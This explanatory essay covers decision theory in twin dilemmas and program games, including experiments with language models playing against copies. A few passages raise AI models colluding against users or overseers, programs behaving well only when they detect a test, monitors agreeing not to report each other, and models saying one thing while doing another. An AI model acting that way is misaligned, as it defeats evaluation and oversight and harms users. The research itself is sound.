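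The two thresholds describe the same opponent in different units. An opponent who copies the other player half the time and otherwise defects will match every defector and half of the cooperators. Lewis measured matching by averaging these two rates, which gives 75%. So "60% similar" is enough for cooperation if it means the chance of copying, but too little if it means the rate of matching, and the prompt doesn't specify which. Two models that switch at 60% and at 80% may apply the same decision theory and differ only in how they interpret the prompt.

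The threshold stays at 1/2 whether the opponent defects or cooperates when it isn't copying, as long as its move in those cases doesn't depend on the agent's. If it cooperated in all those cases instead of defecting, the agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting would both rise by 2(1 − b). In one run at 60%, Gemini worked out that cooperating was better by 0.2 whatever the opponent's independent strategy was.

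Kundu and colleagues generalized this reasoning into a concept they call similarity equilibrium. Suppose all players follow the same strategy and one considers switching to another. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. The players are in equilibrium if, under this assumption, no switch would raise the player's expected payoff. When b is 0, the player expects everyone else to stay put, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the player expects everyone to switch together, so the equilibrium is the best outcome in which all do the same thing, as it is for Hofstadter's superrational players.

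In the prisoner's dilemma, a player in mutual cooperation gets 1 by continuing to cooperate and b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 by switching to defection, which is less than 1 if b is above 1/2. A player in mutual defection gets 0 by continuing to defect and 2b − 1 by switching to cooperation, which is more than 0 under the same condition. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium if b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium if b is below 1/2.

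For games with this structure, the threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains from it. The same threshold applies to how much a CDT agent must care about the other player to cooperate. An agent with a one-half chance of being copied is thus in the same position as an agent that values the other's points at half its own, although the first is selfish.

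Kundu and colleagues tested how five of the models (Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma) responded to changes in the game, and the theory predicted several of the responses. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and the models' behaviour did not change qualitatively. Raising the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10 lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10% to 30%. GPT-5.4 mini still defected. With more time to reason, Gemini came closer to the theory, and at the highest setting it switched sharply from defection to cooperation at a similarity of about 50%.

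In another test, the prompt ranked the four outcomes without giving points. A ranking alone doesn't determine a threshold, but the models made up points, usually the standard ones, and calculated as before.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium. One example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors where a tie pays 1, a win 2 and a loss −2, which has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1. A player who mixes moves would gain by settling on one, because an opponent who copied it would then produce a tie. But a player who has settled on one move would gain by switching to the move that beats it. When a two-player game does have an equilibrium, it falls short of the best matching outcome by at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs. With payoffs from −1 to 2 and b at 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.3.

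Kundu and colleagues describe how models behave, and don't try to settle whether ideal agents should reason this way.

### More players and other games

The models did worse when a third player joined. In the public goods game, each of three players may put 1 unit into a pot, the pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 from its own unit and another 0.5 for each opponent who copies it. If each opponent copies with probability b, the average return is 0.5 + b. Contributing is worthwhile when that exceeds 1, so b must again be above 1/2. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku stopped contributing altogether. Of the five models, only Gemini contributed at high rates, from 60% similarity upwards.

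Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both opponents contribute. A model that focuses on this chance will be too pessimistic, because each opponent's contribution is worth the same whether or not the other contributes.

Low similarity can matter more than high similarity in games where the players don't want to make the same choice. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. Without a similarity score, most of the models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the standard equilibrium. When told the similarity was 0%, however, Gemma always went straight. The reasoning is that a completely dissimilar opponent will not make the same choice, so it will swerve. Two copies of Gemma that both received this false score would crash every time.

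### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do in this game. The models' choices often didn't follow this rule. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Wording also affected some models' choices. When Kundu and colleagues described the same opponent as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", Haiku defected at every level of difference and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, while Gemini's choices hardly changed.

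In a further test, the prompt named the source of the similarity score, such as moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, expert-level exam questions or decision theory puzzles. One questionnaire asked about everyday interests, such as how much the respondent would like to drive a bus. Kundu and colleagues expected agreement on decision theory to matter much more than agreement about driving buses, and the prompt encouraged the models to think hard about the source's relevance. The models cooperated at roughly the same rates whatever the source. However, when the prompt named any source, Haiku became more consistent, and its cooperation rate rose steadily with the score instead of collapsing when the score neared 100%.

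Two of the sources were random noise. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched. The prompt explained this and added that the process ignored anything the agent wrote. Gemini and Haiku still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as meaningless, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite psychology research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

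In the games so far, the experimenters chose the percentage. They also computed real similarity scores for pairs of models by comparing their answers on four of the tests, then had the pairs play. When the score came from moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 0.73, compared with 1 for full cooperation. When it came from the expert exam, the average payoff was 0.02, because the models' answers differed so much that they defected almost every time.

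The average payoff rose from 0.02 to 0.62 when the models assessed the similarity themselves. Each model read the other's exam answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, and estimated how alike they were. These estimates were high. It's hard to say which score was more accurate, since two models can make different mistakes in mathematics and still reason alike about a dilemma. But the estimates depended more on which model was judging than on which model it was judging, which suggests that they measured similarity poorly.

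An agent that cooperates because of a similarity score is easy to exploit. Anyone who controls the score can raise it, induce the agent to cooperate, and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify. An agent that could inspect its opponent's code would need such scores less. Kundu and colleagues also warn that genuine similarity could help agents collude against their users.

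### Training Kimi on twin dilemmas

Training can change how a model plays against its copies, and reinforcement learning, a standard method, favours defection. With this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperated when the stated similarity was high.

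They wrote 32 versions of the dilemma without words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. In one version, two vendors sell the same goods at a one-day fair, and each must decide whether to hold or slash their price. The model plays one vendor, and another instance of the same model, reading the same sheet, plays the other. Holding the price counts as cooperating, and the payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma.

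At each training step, Kimi made sixteen attempts at a prompt. All sixteen came from the same model, but because of random sampling some cooperated and others defected. Suppose that twelve cooperated. Training then worked as follows:

1. Each attempt received a grade equal to its average payoff against the other fifteen. A cooperator faced eleven cooperators and four defectors, for a grade of (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defector faced twelve cooperators and three defectors, for a grade of 24/15, or 1.6.
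2. The average grade in the group was 0.75, so each cooperator was about 0.28 below average and each defector was 0.85 above it.
3. Training made above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely, including the reasoning that led to them. The next group therefore tended to contain more defectors.

Defectors keep their advantage as cooperation falls. If only four of the sixteen cooperate, cooperators get −0.6 and defectors about 0.53, the same gap as before, even though the average grade has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25. If all sixteen cooperate, each gets 1, and if all sixteen defect, each gets 0. In both cases nobody is above average, so training doesn't reinforce anything. The method therefore gives the same training signal for the group's best outcome as for its worst, and it favours defectors whenever the attempts differ.

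Some readers thought the training method must be broken because it lowers the average reward. Others replied that it does what the theory predicts. The method compares different acts while holding the other copies' acts fixed, as a CDT agent does. Training on the raw grades, without subtracting the group's average, would push in the same direction on average but with more noise, so the subtraction isn't the cause. The researchers cite a proof by Bell and colleagues (2021) that a broad class of reinforcement learning agents can settle only on CDT-like behaviour in such situations.

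If training instead gave all copies the team's total payoff, mutual cooperation would score highest. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, suggested giving both copies the same random numbers, so that they always make the same choice. Whenever one copy cooperated, the other would too, so training would favour cooperation.

It isn't obvious that an EDT agent should cooperate in Kimi's situation either. Two instances of Kimi have the same chance of cooperating, but each samples its choice independently. If an instance already knew this chance exactly, its own choice would give it no further evidence about the other's, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it considered every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely, it should expect the other to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself, and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating would then earn 1/3 on average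 and defecting 2/3, so EDT would still recommend defecting. EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent is fairly sure that it nearly always makes the same choice, but doesn't know which.

Training Kimi to defect made it defect more, as expected. The researchers wanted to know whether the training would also change Kimi's opinions about decision theory, and it did. They asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT.

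Kimi also answered 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes. 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Of the 24, only three concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, seven involved predictors, eight involved several parties, and the rest were abstract or about a different cooperation game. The change had therefore spread well beyond the game Kimi had trained on.

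The effect of training varied with the question. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. Its reasoning suggested that the mention of LessWrong led it to arguments for cooperating.

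The researchers deliberately designed their experiment to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on games so close to the twin dilemma. Training on more ordinary tasks with several agents may push models towards CDT much more weakly and noisily, though companies may also do far more of it. Later training might easily reverse the change. The researchers suggest that one team should try to produce the effect in realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it.

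People also disagree about whether it would be bad if reinforcement learning pushed models towards CDT. Copies that follow CDT might fight over resources inside a company's systems and miss forms of cooperation that matter a great deal in the long run. But misaligned copies that follow CDT may find it harder to coordinate against humans. One commenter counted this push among the few effects of reinforcement learning that make people safer by default.

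### Stated views on decision theory

The 130 attitude questions belong to DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist at Redwood Research, wrote most of them. The other 407 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. One asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should put on a sleep mask first. The answer depends on how seeing the money would change her choice and how the predictor would respond, not on which decision theory is right.

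Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Kimi got just under 90% even after being trained to defect. The strongest models score so close to 100% that this part of the benchmark can barely separate them.

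More capable models also tend to give more answers that agree with EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues found this pattern in their original work on the questions. Anthropic found it again in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the company's tests of the model. Kundu and colleagues quote the card's finding that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT".

This doesn't mean that capable models follow EDT. DTBench scores attitudes only as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither, and FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, so an FDT supporter would look like an EDT supporter on those questions. When the researchers in the Kimi experiment asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. One of DTBench's developers has said the team would like to add questions that test for updatelessness,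 which would help distinguish FDT from EDT.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a survey of models' answers to philosophical puzzles, provides similar evidence. According to the survey, the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion. ("Thirder" refers to an unrelated puzzle about probability.) On the usual reading of the smoking lesion, FDT is the only one of the three main theories that recommends both choices.

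One explanation in the survey is that the models have discovered that these answers are correct. Another is that human raters reward such answers during training because they sound thoughtful and cooperative. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspected that models give the answers they predict users want. FDT is an obscure topic, and most people who bring it up like it, so a model might infer the preferred answer from the question.

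In the Kimi experiment, training changed many of the model's answers about which theory is right but barely affected its score on the capability questions. This suggests that two models can understand these problems equally well and still disagree about what to do.

A model may also act differently in a game from how it recommends acting in the abstract. Kimi is the only model that appears in both experiments, and its stated views and behaviour roughly agreed. Before the extra training, it cooperated with opponents it believed were similar and rarely endorsed CDT. Afterwards, it defected against its copies and endorsed CDT more often. For the strongest models, there is much more evidence about opinions than about behaviour, because Kundu and colleagues chose most of their models partly to keep costs down. GPT-5.4 mini's constant defection is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol, which named FDT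 every time, would play.

Commenters on the Kimi experiment disagreed about why stronger models lean away from CDT when reinforcement learning should push them towards it. One of DTBench's developers took this as a sign that AI companies had not yet done much training that rewards defection against copies. Another commenter thought the models might behave like CDT agents while saying otherwise, and called for a benchmark that tests models' real decisions instead of asking for their opinions.

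## Two programs that read each other's code

Even agents that are quite different may be able to work out each other's moves if they can read each other's programs.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by open-source AI systems. Each fund has a final $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both clean their towns, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's climate spending. If only one pays for climate work, that fund gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Subtracting 30,000 from each payoff and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs of the star swap.

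Because both systems are open source, the funds can play a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld traced the setting back to about 1984 and said researchers had since reinvented it about three times.

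### Checking for a copy

The simplest cooperative program, which researchers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 1. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

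However, one extra space in the code is enough to make two CliqueBots defect. So is a harmless difference in wording, such as when one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two funds would probably need different code anyway, since they work on different causes. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but would have to know in advance which ones belong on it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

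### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program could run the opponent's code and copy its move. But if both players submit such a program, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with FairBot, a program that, instead of running its opponent, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The search uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable.

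The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which occurs. It states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The quoted statement says only that the system's proofs of P can be trusted, yet a system that could prove it for every P would prove every statement, including the false ones.

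The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
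3. The formal system can follow this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both FairBots find proofs and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first found this result. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate even if they use different formal systems.

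A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to programs that check proofs only up to a length limit. Two such programs still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this bounded theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code.

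The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. A trusting program, which defects if it can prove its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself, by the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to solve the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the two words throughout turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another of the same length, so the programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot can't be exploited, it defects and gets 2, while the trusting program cooperates and gets −1.

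FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, like the rock with "cooperate" written on it, and so misses a chance to earn 2. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits the constant cooperator. It needs the additional test because FairBot and the constant cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, and differ only in how they treat other programs.

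PrudentBot runs the second test in a stronger formal system, which adds an axiom stating that the original system is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. The search fails only if the original system is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove everything. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

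No program does best against every opponent. Whatever program a player submits, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld found a way to make running the opponent's code work. With a small probability ε, say 1%, the program cooperates without running the opponent's code. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the move the opponent makes there.

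When two of these programs meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But the chain has a probability ε of ending at each level, so the chance that it continues beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The programs therefore halt with probability 1. At ε = 1%, a chain has 99 simulations on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred has more than 460. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each program above it copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate every time.

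A constant defector earns 2 when the ε-program cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε. The rest of the time the ε-program copies the defection and the defector earns 0, for an average of 2ε. More generally, suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability p. The ε-program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the player's average payoff is

2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

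When ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with p, from 2ε for a constant defector to 1 for a program that always cooperates. So neither player can gain by submitting a less cooperative program, and two ε-programs are in equilibrium. At ε = 1%, a constant defector earns 0.02 instead of 1. The ε-program loses 0.01 on average against it, whereas FairBot would lose nothing. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

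Programs that use different methods can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld explained this to Filan using a simpler relative of FairBot. This program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The ε-program either cooperates or copies its opponent, so the statement is easy to prove. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does the ε-program. This means that designers who have never spoken can choose different methods and still cooperate.

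A third player makes this harder, because each program now has two opponents to simulate, and each simulation may start two more. Unless ε is above 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, so that they all stop at the same depth. This works best if the players share a public source of random numbers. With private sources, a player who defects only rarely can be hard to punish, because the other two run different simulations and may not both see the defection.

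### What decision theory adds

A CDT agent can choose a program without difficulty. If one fund has submitted FairBot, the other fund's choice of program physically affects what FairBot does, because FairBot reads that program. Submitting another FairBot earns the second fund 1, and submitting a defector earns it 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that ordinary game theory is therefore enough to analyse the designers' choice, without any theory of how the programs should reason.

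But an AI may have to choose its move after both sides have revealed their code. Suppose a CDT agent reads FairBot's code and then picks the move with the best physical effects. FairBot has already read the agent's code, so the agent's move can no longer affect FairBot's, and the agent defects. If FairBot can work out that the agent reasons this way, it finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well. Both get 0 despite having read each other's code. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats FairBot's proof as depending on the agent's own decision procedure, and both get 1 if FairBot can find the proof.

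A CDT agent has another reason to cooperate with the ε-program, because the agent might be inside one of the program's simulations. This is Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem again. Each real game involves one real run of the agent and, on average, 1 − ε simulated runs. If the agent cooperates in the real run, it lowers its side's payoff by 1, but if it cooperates in a simulated run, the opponent cooperates too, which raises that payoff by 2. If the agent can't tell which run it is in, and weights the two kinds by how often they occur, it should cooperate when 2(1 − ε) is greater than 1, which again means ε below 1/2. The argument assumes that even a simulated agent cares about its side's real payoff.

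So revealing code narrows the gap between decision theories but doesn't close it. A CDT designer who can commit to a program in advance can do as well as anyone, but a CDT agent that stays free to choose until the end does worse against FairBot. The parties' values matter less. Neither FairBot nor the ε-program checks what its opponent wants, so each works as well for one set of goals as for another, provided that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

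Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than 0. There are also many lopsided equilibria. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, and both programs defect if the opponent submits anything else. With the payoffs used here, the constant cooperator earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and its partner earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The constant cooperator still has no reason to deviate, since it would then earn at most 0. In general, programs can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least as much as mutual defection, which leaves open how they should divide the surplus.

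Evolution might favour the cooperative equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs, including FairBot under another name, play a version of the dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 and gives the other player 3. They found three groups of equilibria: one with full cooperation, one with full defection, and one where both players cooperate 11 times in 18. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, often with FairBot coexisting with more trusting programs. When they added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent, 97.5% of populations still ended in full cooperation. The outcome depends on which programs are available at the start, but no program in these populations needed a theory of rational choice to cooperate.

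### Knowing which code is running

All of this assumes that the code a player reveals is the code that runs. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. One of the funds could publish FairBot and secretly run a program that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other can observe, the players can sustain only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The theorem covers players who don't randomise between programs. Testing the other program doesn't solve the problem if the program can distinguish a test from the real game, because its owner can make it cooperate only in tests. This is a real concern with AI models, which sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated.

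Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. In another experiment by Duclaux and colleagues, each program received only probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with was high enough. When the programs required 80%, and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

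More transparency isn't always desirable. Some safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another's work, and systems that know a lot about each other may find it easier to agree not to report misbehaviour, which an overseer would consider collusion. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

Modern AI is based on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical parameters. Even someone who has all the parameters usually can't prove much about what the network will do. A further question is whether humans could read an AI well enough to bargain with it.

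*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a version of the program game with adjustable parameters instead of written code. In its simplest model, each player has a single parameter. Raising it makes the player more likely to cooperate, and raises the opponent's chance of cooperating by γ times as much. With the payoffs used here, a player who raises its parameter slightly loses 1 for each unit of cooperation it adds and gains 2γ from the opponent's added cooperation. Near the midpoint, where both players are equally likely to cooperate or defect, selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above 1/2. This matches the earlier thresholds for caring about the other player and for being copied.

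Todorov and colleagues then used small neural networks that also learned how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the threshold learned to cooperate. Those that started with no response to the opponent didn't reliably learn to respond, even though they could have represented such a response. Access to the opponent's parameters is therefore not enough, because a learning system also has to learn to use them. The model also assumes that each player has full access to the other's parameters.

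### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, few programs could make much sense of an arbitrary opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored it and played at random. Oesterheld recalls that programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

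Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. That is accurate enough to guide a choice, but far from the certainty FairBot requires.

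Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, an earlier relative of the model trained on twin dilemmas, write programs for the game. In each of ten cycles, each program played ten rounds against another, and the models could then read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some models only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The models told to deceive wrote the most exploitative programs but didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

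The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The game was repeated, so they could cooperate without reading any code, which makes the experiment weak evidence about one-shot dilemmas. The researchers also calculated which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

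Another approach uses a language model inside the game to interpret the opponent's strategy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does this with strategies written as code. In Glass's game, players instead write their strategies in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes it all, and a language model makes that choice after reading both players' strategies. Both players in each pair take a turn as dictator.

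Mirror, which shares with exactly those who would share with it, ranked first among Glass's nine strategies. The strategy that always took came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Cooperation required a fairly small sacrifice in this game, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, compared with twice as much in the star swap. Glass also wrote the strategies, so the ranking might change with a different set.

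When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, which is the same puzzle FairBot faces. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to settle it, but Claude Opus 4.6, the model that judged the games, read the two documents and chose to share. A model can also recognise a cooperative strategy in unfamiliar wording, which CliqueBot can't, but it can misread a strategy too. In Glass's game, a strategy loses about five times as much when it misses out on a share because it was misread as when it gives one by mistake, so it has more to gain from being easy to read than from reading others well.

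## Dividing a surplus in the ultimatum game

Two programs that read each other's code can agree to cooperate and still disagree about how to divide the gains. Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game, which two people play once. An experimenter puts up $10. One player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. The responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

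*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares the ultimatum game to the sale of the only used car in town to the only buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of the $3,000 surplus, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the game.

The lopsided program equilibria pose the same problem, since the player with the smaller share can only accept it or end up with nothing.

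### How a stubborn responder gets $9.99

A CDT responder accepts an offer of one cent, because once the offer has arrived, rejecting it only loses money. An EDT responder also accepts, because once it has seen the offer, its choice gives it no new evidence about the offer. A proposer who knows this offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

An updateless LDT responder instead chooses a policy that covers every possible offer, and takes into account how the policy affects what the proposer will offer. Yudkowsky argues that such a responder can take nearly everything from a CDT proposer:

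1. The responder considers a policy of rejecting every offer below $9.99.
2. The proposer works out how the responder would answer each offer, for example by simulating it. Any offer below $9.99 would earn the proposer nothing, and an offer of $9.99 would earn it a cent.
3. The proposer prefers a cent to nothing, so it offers $9.99.
4. The responder foresees this. No other policy would earn it more, so it adopts this one.

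| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| LDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| CDT | LDT | $0.01 | $9.99 |
| LDT | LDT | no agreed answer | no agreed answer |

A CDT agent that meets an LDT agent therefore gets one cent, whether it proposes or responds. In the twin dilemma, switching from CDT to LDT made both players richer. Here the total is $10 either way, so the LDT agent's gain comes entirely out of the CDT agent's share.

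The argument assumes that the responder can predict the proposer and the proposer knows the responder's policy. If the responder cannot predict the proposer, it may turn down a good offer. For example, a proposer who offers everyone $4 without studying them will not raise the offer, so a responder who holds out for more loses $4.

The second assumption has to hold almost perfectly. Suppose the proposer thinks that the responder will insist on at least D dollars with probability r, and will otherwise accept a cent. Offering D earns the proposer 10 − D dollars for certain, while offering a cent earns about 10(1 − r) dollars on average, so the proposer offers D only if it is less than about 10r. To get $9.99, the responder needs a proposer who is about 99.9% sure of its policy. If the proposer is only 60% sure, the most the responder can get is about $6.

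A CDT agent that foresaw the danger could also commit in advance to resist, though Yudkowsky expects LDT agents to exploit the successors the CDT agent builds as well.

A responder's stubbornness works on a CDT proposer whatever its source. A simple machine that rejected everything below $9.99 would do just as well as an LDT agent. A CDT responder that values taking a dollar from the proposer as much as gaining a dollar itself will reject every offer below $5, and a proposer who knows this will offer $5. With enough spite, a CDT agent can do as well as an LDT agent here, just as it could in the twin dilemma if it cared enough about the other player.

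### When both players follow LDT

Nobody has derived from LDT how two LDT agents should split the money. If each does what it would have liked to commit to beforehand, the proposer offers only a cent, the responder rejects anything less than $9.99, and both get nothing. There is no obvious reason to treat either agent as having committed first.

Yudkowsky thinks an LDT proposer facing a robot designed to reject anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the robot averages no more than about $5. Otherwise anyone could profit by building such a robot or becoming one. But a farmer should not refuse a poor harvest as an "unfair" split with the field, since nobody designed the field to extract concessions.

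An LDT proposer may treat two responders with the same policy differently if they came to have it in different ways. Against such a proposer, a naturally stubborn object can earn more than an LDT agent that copies its behaviour. This complicates the claim that LDT agents do best whenever only behaviour determines the payoffs.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* argues that two players who consider that they might have had each other's roles would settle on an even split, with each making a fair offer because the other would have done the same in its place. However, any split that they accept in both roles gives each of them $5 on average, so an even split is better only if they value the first few dollars more than the last few or have some other reason to prefer equality.

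### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Suppose a responder thinks $5 is fair. If it rejected everything below $5, it would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair. If it accepted everything, proposers who could predict this would offer a cent. Yudkowsky suggests accepting a low offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would.

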